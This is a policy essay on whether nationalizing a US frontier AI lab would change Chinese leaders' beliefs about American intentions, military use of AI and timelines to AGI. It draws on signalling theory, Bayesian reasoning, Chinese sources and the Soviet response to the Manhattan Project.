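# Would Nationalizing a US AI Lab Tell Beijing Anything New?

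## What nationalization means and how a rival learns from it

Nationalization is the transfer of a private business to the state. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually refers to a government takeover of a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and private investors own all three. If the US government took one of them over, China's leaders would study the act for evidence of American plans. People disagree about how much they would learn.

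One view is that Beijing would learn very little. Beijing here means China's central leadership and the ministries, military and intelligence bodies that advise it, which may disagree with one another. It already treats AI as a strategic priority and already faces US controls on advanced chips. On this view, it also assumes that the labs serve the American state, so a takeover would only formalize what it already took for granted. The other view is that Beijing would learn something because the act would be so drastic. Governments do not normally confiscate companies that investors talk of valuing at a trillion dollars, so a Chinese official who watched it happen would want to know what Washington had found out. He might conclude that very powerful AI was closer than he had thought, or that the United States meant to use it against China.

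Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which people apply to anything from a small shareholding to outright confiscation.

### The range of state control

Reporting duties are at the light end. A lab has to tell the government about its large training runs, safety tests or accidents, and its owners still decide everything else. Early access goes further, because officials test a new model before its public release, which in practice gives them a chance to object. The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 falls somewhere near this end, since AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits.

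Soft nationalization occurs when measures of this kind accumulate, together with defence contracts and limits on release, while the lab stays in private hands. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure. By that definition, he writes, the nationalization of AI is already under way. Usage varies, though. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reserves "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals and "hard" for outright government ownership.

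A government shareholding can bring almost no control or a great deal, depending less on the percentage than on the rights that come with the shares. The US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed offering it 5% of the company. Kalash would put any public stake in a separate fund and cap or suspend its votes. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that the government could block decisions it judged harmful.

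The state can also use a compelled-access order to obtain a model or service that a company does not want to provide on the state's terms. The obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic during a contract dispute in February 2026. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent some years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes a fictional escalation of that dispute. The government first uses its priority rights to get an existing model on its own terms, but within a quarter that model has fallen behind the market. It then obtains the newest model, which refuses certain military and surveillance tasks because of its training, so the government orders the lab to produce a version without those refusals. The law is unclear here,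 since the state would be compelling a company to make something that does not yet exist. Senior researchers leave, investors cut the company's valuation, and the government ends up guaranteeing its debts in return for board seats, reporting requirements and more classified work.

The most extreme form of nationalization is a full takeover with classified research. Researchers need security clearances, publication stops, and officials choose which customers, if any, may still use the models. A seizure, in the strict sense, occurs when the government takes the final say over a lab's models and research without the owners' free consent. Ownership is separate from this control, since a state could hold half the shares and decide nothing, or decide everything through orders without owning a share. This makes it hard for a foreign observer to tell who controls a lab, because share registers and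 stock-exchange filings are easy to read from abroad and the terms of a classified order are not.

### Who wanted it in 2026, and why

The people who called for nationalization in 2026 had little in common in their reasons. Senator Sanders argued that the labs built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission, so it was only fair for the public to hold half of the largest companies through a one-time tax payable in stock. Fortune (2026) thought the plan unlikely to become law, while Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that it did not go far enough. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went furthest in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation.

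The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a quite different case for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They point out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a little behind the best. Investors may therefore give up on the labs. If that happens, Schneier and Sanders say, the government should take over the failing companies, run their research like that of the national laboratories, and treat their computing as a public utility. The public labs would pursue useful products and drop the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

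Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reports that Trump spoke in June of a "partnership in this revolution". In November he said that it was "probably not too late" for a public stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Some industry leaders entertained the idea too. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as having long thought that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not consider it very likely on the current course. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned in the same weeks that labs which destroyed office jobs and snubbed the military would bring nationalization on themselves. By September he was more cynical. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), he thought that Anthropic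 and OpenAI had started to talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities and shore up their finances.

Opponents came mostly from the free-market side. Thierer argued that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that broad taxes or general regulation could address the same concerns. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) objected that the state is the actor most likely to use AI for mass surveillance. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), criticized the hypocrisy of Republicans who had spent years calling their opponents socialists.

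None of this had brought a seizure close by December 2026. AP reported that Trump was encouraging what he called "self-policing". Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counted at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a presidential veto. A takeover by this administration would therefore sharply reverse its stated policy, and a foreign analyst would look for the cause.

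### Three beliefs a seizure might move

The first belief concerns timelines, or how soon Washington expects AGI or AI that can improve itself. *AI wars*, a July 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, argues that if the labs are right about superintelligence, its capabilities may be so powerful that Washington will insist on monopolizing them. Beijing could reason in reverse and take a seizure as a sign that Washington believes the labs.

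A takeover alone would not reveal American intent. The government might take over a lab to outpace China, to keep its secrets from Chinese spies, to slow down a technology it had come to fear, or to spread the profits among voters. Each aim calls for a different Chinese response.

The remaining belief is about whether advanced AI is mainly a commercial product with some military uses or a weapons programme with a commercial arm. A seizure would add to already plentiful evidence on this question. Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026 with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after the Pentagon had broken with the company.

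This list omits the models' abilities because Beijing may already know them. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and so has more extensive access to American frontier models than the US government has. Even if he is right, stolen weights would reveal a model's abilities, but Beijing would still have to infer from US conduct what the president expects of its successors or intends to do with them.

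### How much one event can teach

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to follow in odds form. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The probability an observer gives the claim before the evidence arrives is the prior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the event is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule then reads:

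odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Suppose two Chinese analysts are assessing the claim that Washington expects AGI within a few years. The first gives it a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, and the second gives it 20%, or 1 to 4. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of opinion in Beijing. Both analysts then see an event that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first analyst's odds rise to 36 to 1, or about 97%, and the second's rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. Both reasoned correctly from the same event, but the second analyst's estimate rose far more because the first was already nearly convinced.

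So the view that Beijing would learn nothing is a claim about what Beijing already believes. It can be true for some beliefs and some government offices but not for others.

The other quantity is the likelihood ratio, which shrinks when the act has other plausible causes. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a seizure in a given year is 8% if Washington expects AGI soon and 2% if it does not. That gives the ratio of four. Now suppose the labs run into financial trouble of the kind Schneier and Sanders describe, and the prospect of a rescue adds six percentage points to both figures. The chances become 14% and 8%, and the ratio falls to 1.75. The doubtful analyst now moves from 20% to about 30% instead of 50%, and the confident one from 90% to 94%. Both learn less from the same takeover because a government that cared nothing for AGI might also have done it.

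The American debate therefore offers observers in Beijing several explanations for nationalization that involve neither imminent AGI nor a plan against China, including those from Senator Sanders on fairness, Karp on lawsuits and Schneier on bankruptcy. Circumstances can rule some of them out. If the government seized a profitable lab in a calm market shortly after a classified briefing, the financial explanation would become much less plausible and the ratio would rise again.

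A rival would learn much less from a year without a seizure than from a seizure. On the first set of figures, such a year has a probability of 92% if Washington expects AGI soon and 98% if it does not, so the doubtful analyst's estimate of the chance that Washington expects AGI soon would drop only from 20% to 19%. The labs' continued private ownership is therefore weak evidence that Washington thinks AGI is far off.

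### Signals, indices and common knowledge

Probability theory doesn't explain how to estimate likelihood ratios when the other side may be trying to mislead. The political scientist Robert Jervis addressed that problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act that conveys a message by shared convention, such as a president's speech promising that America will lead in AI. A liar can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is conduct that observers think is too closely tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions to be easy to fake, such as moving several hundred researchers to a guarded site and ending their publications. Jervis warned that once a government knows which indices its rival watches, it has a reason to manipulate them.

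The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) that cost makes a deliberate message believable. A costly signal is one that a government would be unlikely to send if it did not mean it. Leaders can sink costs at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that would hurt them at home if they backed down.

Washington would certainly lose a lot by seizing a lab. In jhallard's scenario, the government ends up controlling a company that has lost its researchers, its investors and its place at the frontier. The scenario is a thought experiment by someone with a stake in how outsiders see such labs, but its basic mechanism is plausible, since the researchers who matter most also have the most freedom to leave. Beijing could reasonably conclude from such losses that Washington wanted something badly, but it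 could not tell what. Rescuing a bankrupt lab is expensive too, and a president who seized a company to please voters would lose about as much talent as one who did it to prepare for war.

An event can also matter without anyone learning a new fact from it, if it makes a fact common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Michael Chwe examines this idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001). His best-known example is advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where each viewer knows that a huge number of other people are seeing the same commercial.

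A public takeover would work similarly. A Chinese official may have assumed for years that the labs answer to the American state, and he doesn't have to act on that assumption as long as nobody asks what he has done about it. After a public seizure, his superiors know about it and know that he knows, and Washington knows that they all saw it. He may then have to propose a response even though he learned nothing new from the seizure.

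## What Beijing already assumes about American AI

Outsiders infer the assumptions of China's leaders from speeches, ministry statements, state newspapers, policy plans and the journals in which Chinese officers and scholars write for one another. These sources are only indirect evidence of belief, because a spokesman who answers a foreign journalist has a message to deliver, and an engineer who warns in a defence journal that China is falling behind may want a larger budget. Decisions that require sacrifice are better evidence than words, for the reasons Fearon gave, but there are fewer of them and they are harder to interpret. As a result, outsiders know much more about some of Beijing's beliefs than about others.

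### What Washington wants

Beijing's view of American intent is well documented. On 6 March 2023 Xi Jinping told a group of political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, and state media published his words. Chinese leaders had usually complained about "certain countries" rather than naming the United States. Five months before the speech, Washington had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

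Chinese specialists describe containment as a settled US policy that survives changes of president. In Fudan University's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, the editors trace it from the blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei under Trump's first administration, through Biden's term, to reports that the second Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) describes a "three-pronged containment strategy" covering chips, chip manufacturing and cloud computing. In East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, says that Washington regards AI leadership as central to its global leadership.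 She adds that some Americans portray Chinese AI as a threat to justify containment.

An exchange in September 2026 shows how officials and state media apply this assumption to the labs. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of frontier models. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and that he wanted to keep the restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

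The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, replied on Sunday with an editorial about the American "tech right" and its Cold War playbook. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU.* (2026), the editorial claimed that the language of safety hid an agenda, and that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap had widened. As proof, it listed the ban on selling chips and machinery, the campaign against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more advanced one), and tighter security at the labs to stop the theft of model weights. The last is an odd inclusion, since guarding weights harms only a rival who means to steal them. The writers were apparently ready to count almost any American precaution as a move against China.

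The foreign ministry was milder. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest. The Commerce Ministry, responding to a separate American complaint about distillation, accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

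Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had also published an essay that Sunday, in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. It was probably not a reply to Amodei. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that the timing was coordinated, and Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down. The essay is better evidence of how the security services think because he was writing for Chinese officials on a subject he had chosen. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers and warns that countries with an advantage in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolize industry standards and build closed ecosystems.

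Chen, China's security minister, ranked political security first among six risks, ahead of cyberattacks and espionage. He feared that "hostile forces" would use generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation at low cost. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*, also has a section on putting political security first. American officials tend to think of AI competition in economic and military terms, while Chen worries first about threats to Party rule.

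Any one of these statements is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe, because they would make it whether they believed it or not. China's conduct is better evidence. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, the China technology specialist Kyle Chan says that the chip controls slow Chinese labs in the near term but give policymakers a strong incentive to build their own supply chain. Replacing better foreign suppliers is expensive and means using inferior products for years. Leaders who expected relations to recover soon would have much less reason to do it.

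This belief in containment is firm but broad. It covers both a government that wants to outsell China in software and one that wants to disable China's military, and these call for very different responses. Beijing seems much less sure of the darker possibilities. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, on how AGI might affect US-China competition. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* attacked the report for discussing strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. The newspaper stressed the think tank's closeness to official Washington, noting that Kurt Campbell, later a White House official, had helped found it. Yet it wrote only that such ideas might one day become policy, which implies that they had not yet.

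These sources also don't show that Beijing regards the labs as instruments of the American state. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, Trump called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, so the president and the lab's chief executive publicly disagreed about the essay's main proposal. The Global Times could still accuse Amodei of containment without claiming that he took orders, because he and the government both wanted to stay ahead of China. A seizure would put the lab under government command, so Beijing could still learn something about the relationship between the labs and the state even if it learned nothing about American hostility.

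### How military the technology is

The most systematic evidence on military AI comes from articles written mostly for other Chinese specialists. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. The study combines a reading of each article with a software count of the most frequent words. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics at military institutes, universities and companies.

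The earliest article, from 1988, already urged China to have "some sense of urgency" because the United States was developing AI systems to support military decisions. The Chinese defense community then showed little interest until 2015, when a series of American events began to revive it. In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, had announced the Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve the American military advantage through new technology. Many Chinese strategists understood it as a plan to use AI against China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, defeated one of the world's best Go players. Later that year the White House published two reports on AI, which Chinese strategists interpreted as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national strategy. China's own national plan followed in July 2017.

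Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The usual tone is anxious admiration. Chinese writers wanted to close the gap and borrowed American concepts to do so. Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that mechanized forces could catch up by buying equipment but that AI was different: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

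AlphaGo matters most for the question of a seizure. A commercial lab built it to play a board game, yet the most cited and most downloaded article in the collection, by Hu and two colleagues, analyses its technical principles and their use in military command. Chinese defence researchers treated the technology as military before the Pentagon adopted it. If they reasoned about American labs the same way in 2026, a government takeover would hardly change their view of what the models could do in a war.

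This evidence has limits. People who put "military" and "intelligent" in a title are mostly enthusiasts, as the study acknowledges, and sceptics may be more common elsewhere. Two of the few in the study, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, argued in 2022 that building military theory on a vague understanding of AI would cause inefficiency and disorder. All 140 articles are public, so they exclude classified assessments, and they do not state the PLA's official position. Word counts measure attention, not fear, and a writer may mention the United States often because he wants to copy it. The collection ends in 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect on Chinese journals and before the frontier labs became major defence suppliers.

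Later material points the same way, though nobody has studied it as systematically. Scholars at Huaqiao University argue in *A Reshaped World?*, written after ChatGPT's launch and translated by CSIS, that leadership in AI will help decide how power is distributed among states. Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Strategy and Power*, directly address companies' role in the militarization of AI. They had plenty of American material to draw on. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the data company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and how its founder, Alexandr Wang, told a congressional panel that the country quickest to integrate new technology into warfighting would win.

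By 2026 Chinese officials were naming individual products. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen's essay cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen thought such abilities put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also listed AI's effect on military operations among his six risks. The minister thus treated the products of two privately owned American companies as matters of national security. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic earlier in the year may have persuaded some Chinese analysts that a lab could refuse the military, but it also confirmed that the military wanted the lab's technology.

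### How soon Washington expects AGI

A seizure could affect how soon Beijing thinks Washington expects AGI, but nearly all the published evidence is about how soon Beijing itself expects AGI.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's first national AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's leading AI power by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, say that Chinese leaders then mainly thought of AI as a set of applications, such as facial recognition cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came as a shock because it showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. In response, the government softened its draft rules for generative AI and concentrated on catching up. Confidence returned in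 early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In both cases, Beijing revised its view of AI because a private company had released a product.

Policies since then have focused on spreading AI through the economy. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the commanding heights in industrial applications. Early in 2026, according to the Substack commentator 赵明兰 (Zhao Minglan), Xi told ministers and provincial officials that AI was an epochal technology comparable to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions changed the world over decades as people found uses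 for them, so someone who expected a sudden leap to superintelligence would probably have chosen a different comparison.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke conclude from evidence of this kind that China is not racing to AGI. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), they argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. They add that the top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Chan says in the Brookings podcast that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they believe in the technology but are not preoccupied with reaching human-level machines. He had already testified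 to a congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026).

Other researchers think this reading takes official vocabulary too literally. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) points out that the state builds computing centres, funds research programmes, sets standards for evaluating models, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. On this account, Beijing can spread AI and pursue AGI at the same time.

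An earlier version of the argument appears in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), where Hannas, Chang and colleagues found that the 2017 plan aimed for a "first mover advantage". They took this to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI may eventually be able to produce better versions of itself. They also described work towards more general AI at some thirty Chinese organizations, including Baidu, Alibaba's research academy and a state-backed institute in Beijing with "general artificial intelligence" in its name. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a later paper from the same Georgetown University research centre, CSET, concluded from peer-reviewed Chinese publications that the move towards broadly capable AI was state policy.

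Part of this dispute is about definitions. Hannas and colleagues reject the term AGI and use "general AI" for software that can handle unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. A government can want such software without believing that AGI will arrive within five years. Wu's remarks are weak evidence about the state because he sells computing services and has commercial reasons to promise superintelligence. The absence of a visible Manhattan Project does not rule out a secret one. The most defensible reading is that Beijing funds research that could lead to AGI but does not base its economic strategy on AGI arriving soon.

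That still seemed to be true in September 2026. In Chen's account, Xi instructed China to emphasize "an application-oriented approach" and keep security as the baseline. But the sense of danger had changed. The Business Times called Chen's essay one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses AI's risks, and a day after it appeared the Cyberspace Administration issued a revised governance framework that lists loss of control as a core risk. Rao (2026) notes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing gave these warnings while dismissing American calls to slow down. Officials could be worried about what models already do, so the warnings don't show that they hold a firm view about AGI.

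There is much less evidence of what Beijing thinks Washington expects, and American conduct has given it mixed signals. The heads of the labs predict AGI within a few years. The Biden administration reportedly designed its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI, but The Wire China essay describes the Trump administration of 2025 as more sceptical and more interested in making American technology dominant worldwide. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else will matter" if China took the lead. An analyst in Beijing could read his remark as a hint about superintelligence or as ordinary rhetoric about competition.

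He would also find Americans who dismiss the subject as salesmanship. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke contend that American companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation, and David Edelman, a former White House official, says in the Brookings podcast that talk of a race often serves to justify policies after the fact. Chinese scholars follow this argument closely. In March 2026, for example, a Fudan University centre published *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a review of a report by the American think tank RAND. The more familiar these scholars are with the argument, the less reason they have to assume that official Washington expects AGI soon.

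### What Beijing can see for itself

Chinese analysts can check some of these claims directly. American labs publish research papers and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that their models now do part of the companies' own AI research. Such claims help attract investors, so a careful reader would discount them, but anyone can learn from public sources that the labs are trying to automate their own work. The labs also publish their political views. Fudan University noted a May 2026 Anthropic paper on two scenarios for global AI leadership, which argues that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models.

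Data centres are harder to exaggerate. Chan cites estimates that spending on new data centres and computing equipment in the United States will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Edelman cautions that far fewer projects are on their way to completion than companies have announced, so finished buildings and their power connections are more informative than press releases. They come close to an index in Jervis's sense, since nobody builds a gigawatt of computing to mislead a foreign intelligence service. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) mentions that Chinese state media already cover this construction, including its effect on energy costs. But the construction shows what investors expect, and they may be much more optimistic than the president's intelligence advisers.

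Distillation gives Chinese developers a closer view of the models themselves. The White House's science office accused foreign actors, principally in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against Chinese developers in a joint advisory. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice. If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies have tested the leading models far more thoroughly than an ordinary customer would. They would know a great deal about what those models can do, but nothing about systems the labs have not released.

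In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While pursuing business ventures in China, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. The verdict does not establish that the Chinese government obtained the files. Wiblin suggests that Beijing may be stealing model weights on a large scale. This claim goes well beyond the public evidence, although successful theft of that kind would not normally become public.

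Meanwhile, American companies and officials have been closing some of the ordinary channels. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 the company had barred firms majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever they operate. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, complained in China Daily that Washington had demanded that two Anthropic models be suspended for all foreign nationals. An article on Fudan University's site describes visa refusals for Chinese doctoral students and academic visits that have become "tricky and sensitive". The barriers don't keep everyone out, however. Martin reports that Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to search for software vulnerabilities, including two people it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

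Chinese companies also build models close to the frontier. Edelman says that estimates of the American lead range from three to eighteen months. Engineers that close can judge for themselves how fast the technology is improving and which methods have stopped working, so a Chinese leader could get an informed forecast of AGI at home. That expertise does not show what the US president believes, and outsiders do not know what sources China has inside the American government.

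### The firmest and the weakest assumptions

Beijing's strongest belief about American AI is that the United States wants to hold China back. China's leaders, ministries and scholars all say so, and the country has spent heavily in ways consistent with their meaning it. The belief that advanced AI is a military technology is nearly as strong, although the best study of it covers the years before today's labs became important. It is less clear how closely Beijing thinks those labs are tied to the American military.

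Beijing's weakest assumption is about when Washington expects AGI. Chinese policy suggests that China's leaders have not committed to an early date for AGI, and American officials have given no consistent account of when they expect it. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably think it likely or unlikely that the White House believes the labs' forecasts, so one striking event could change his estimate considerably.

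This evidence comes mainly from what Chinese officials and scholars have been willing to publish, which may not match what they believe. A leader who privately expected AGI within three years would have good reason to talk about AI in factories and hospitals instead, since alarm would invite tighter American controls. An official who thought Washington too divided to contain anyone would still denounce containment, because that is the Party's line. Public statements could therefore understate or overstate Beijing's concerns, and they are probably least reliable on timelines, where China has the most to gain from concealing what it thinks.

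## The Soviet Union and the Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

Historians can check what Soviet leaders said about the atomic bomb against their secret files, which nobody outside China can yet do for Chinese leaders and AI. During the Second World War the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. Soviet leaders knew about it from their spies well before Washington announced it, so their files show how much a government can still learn from the announcement of a project it already knew about.

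The main account in English is *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) by the Stanford historian David Holloway, who interviewed the surviving Soviet physicists as official secrecy loosened. Russia has since declassified many more documents. Holloway said in 2018 that these documents would change some things in the book but not its fundamental story (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*).

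### Expectations before the war

Soviet physicists could tell without American help that a bomb might be possible. By 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus sets off others, would need only about ten kilograms of material. They used a method that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it. He and Otto Frisch used the same method in the secret memorandum that started the British bomb project.

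Soviet officials were much less interested. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) was a last attempt to persuade them to start a military programme, although leading Moscow scientists had criticized the idea. Most experts thought practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001). So when the first reports of foreign bomb projects reached Moscow, the officials who read them already thought a usable bomb was unlikely.

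### The missing articles

After Germany invaded in June 1941, most Soviet physicists left nuclear research for war work. Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, was serving as a lieutenant when he got hold of some recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he noticed they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western physicists were working on a bomb and had made their results secret. He wrote to leading physicists and to officials, who ignored him, and finally to Stalin.

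Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, dates the letter to Stalin to April 1942. Shamberg puts it in the middle of that year and thinks it decided nothing, since Stalin already had numerous reports from his spies. Leonid Kvasnikov, head of scientific espionage in the secret police, had also noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles on uranium, and he asked his officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was going on.

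Flyorov was right that the West's silence on fission concealed a secret project, but a lack of publications is ambiguous evidence. Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on fission too, and they had no bomb project. Igor Kurchatov, who later led one, was protecting ships against magnetic mines, and the German invasion had kept Khariton and Zeldovich from publishing their last calculations. An American who looked for new Soviet papers on fission in early 1942 would probably have found hardly any, and would have been wrong to infer a secret programme. The Western silence was suspicious because fission had been one of the liveliest subjects in physics only two years earlier, and laboratories in several countries had stopped publishing on it at about the same time. From this Flyorov could infer that a secret project probably existed, but not how large it was, which method it used or whether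 it was close to success.

### What the spies supplied

Before Flyorov wrote, Soviet intelligence already had better information than he did. In September 1941 its London office reported that a British committee expected a bomb within about two years. In October Moscow received the report of the MAUD Committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked to check the Frisch-Peierls argument. They had concluded that a bomb could be made with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium (uranium with an increased share of the isotope that splits most easily). Holloway thinks the source was John Cairncross, a British official and Soviet agent, while Shamberg attributes the September report to Donald Maclean, a member of the same spy ring.

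The Soviet government took months to act on intelligence about British atomic research. On 10 March 1942 the secret police prepared a letter to Stalin, signed by their chief, Lavrentiy Beria, that summarized the British work and recommended that the Soviet Union coordinate its own. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed the Soviet State Defense Committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942). It instructed the Academy of Sciences to resume fission research, set up a special laboratory and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible, but Stalin had not yet ordered one built.

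Kurchatov, whom the government chose to run the work, read the British report that autumn. In Holloway's paraphrase, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. The report was far more useful to him than it had been in Beria's office, where nobody could judge the physics.

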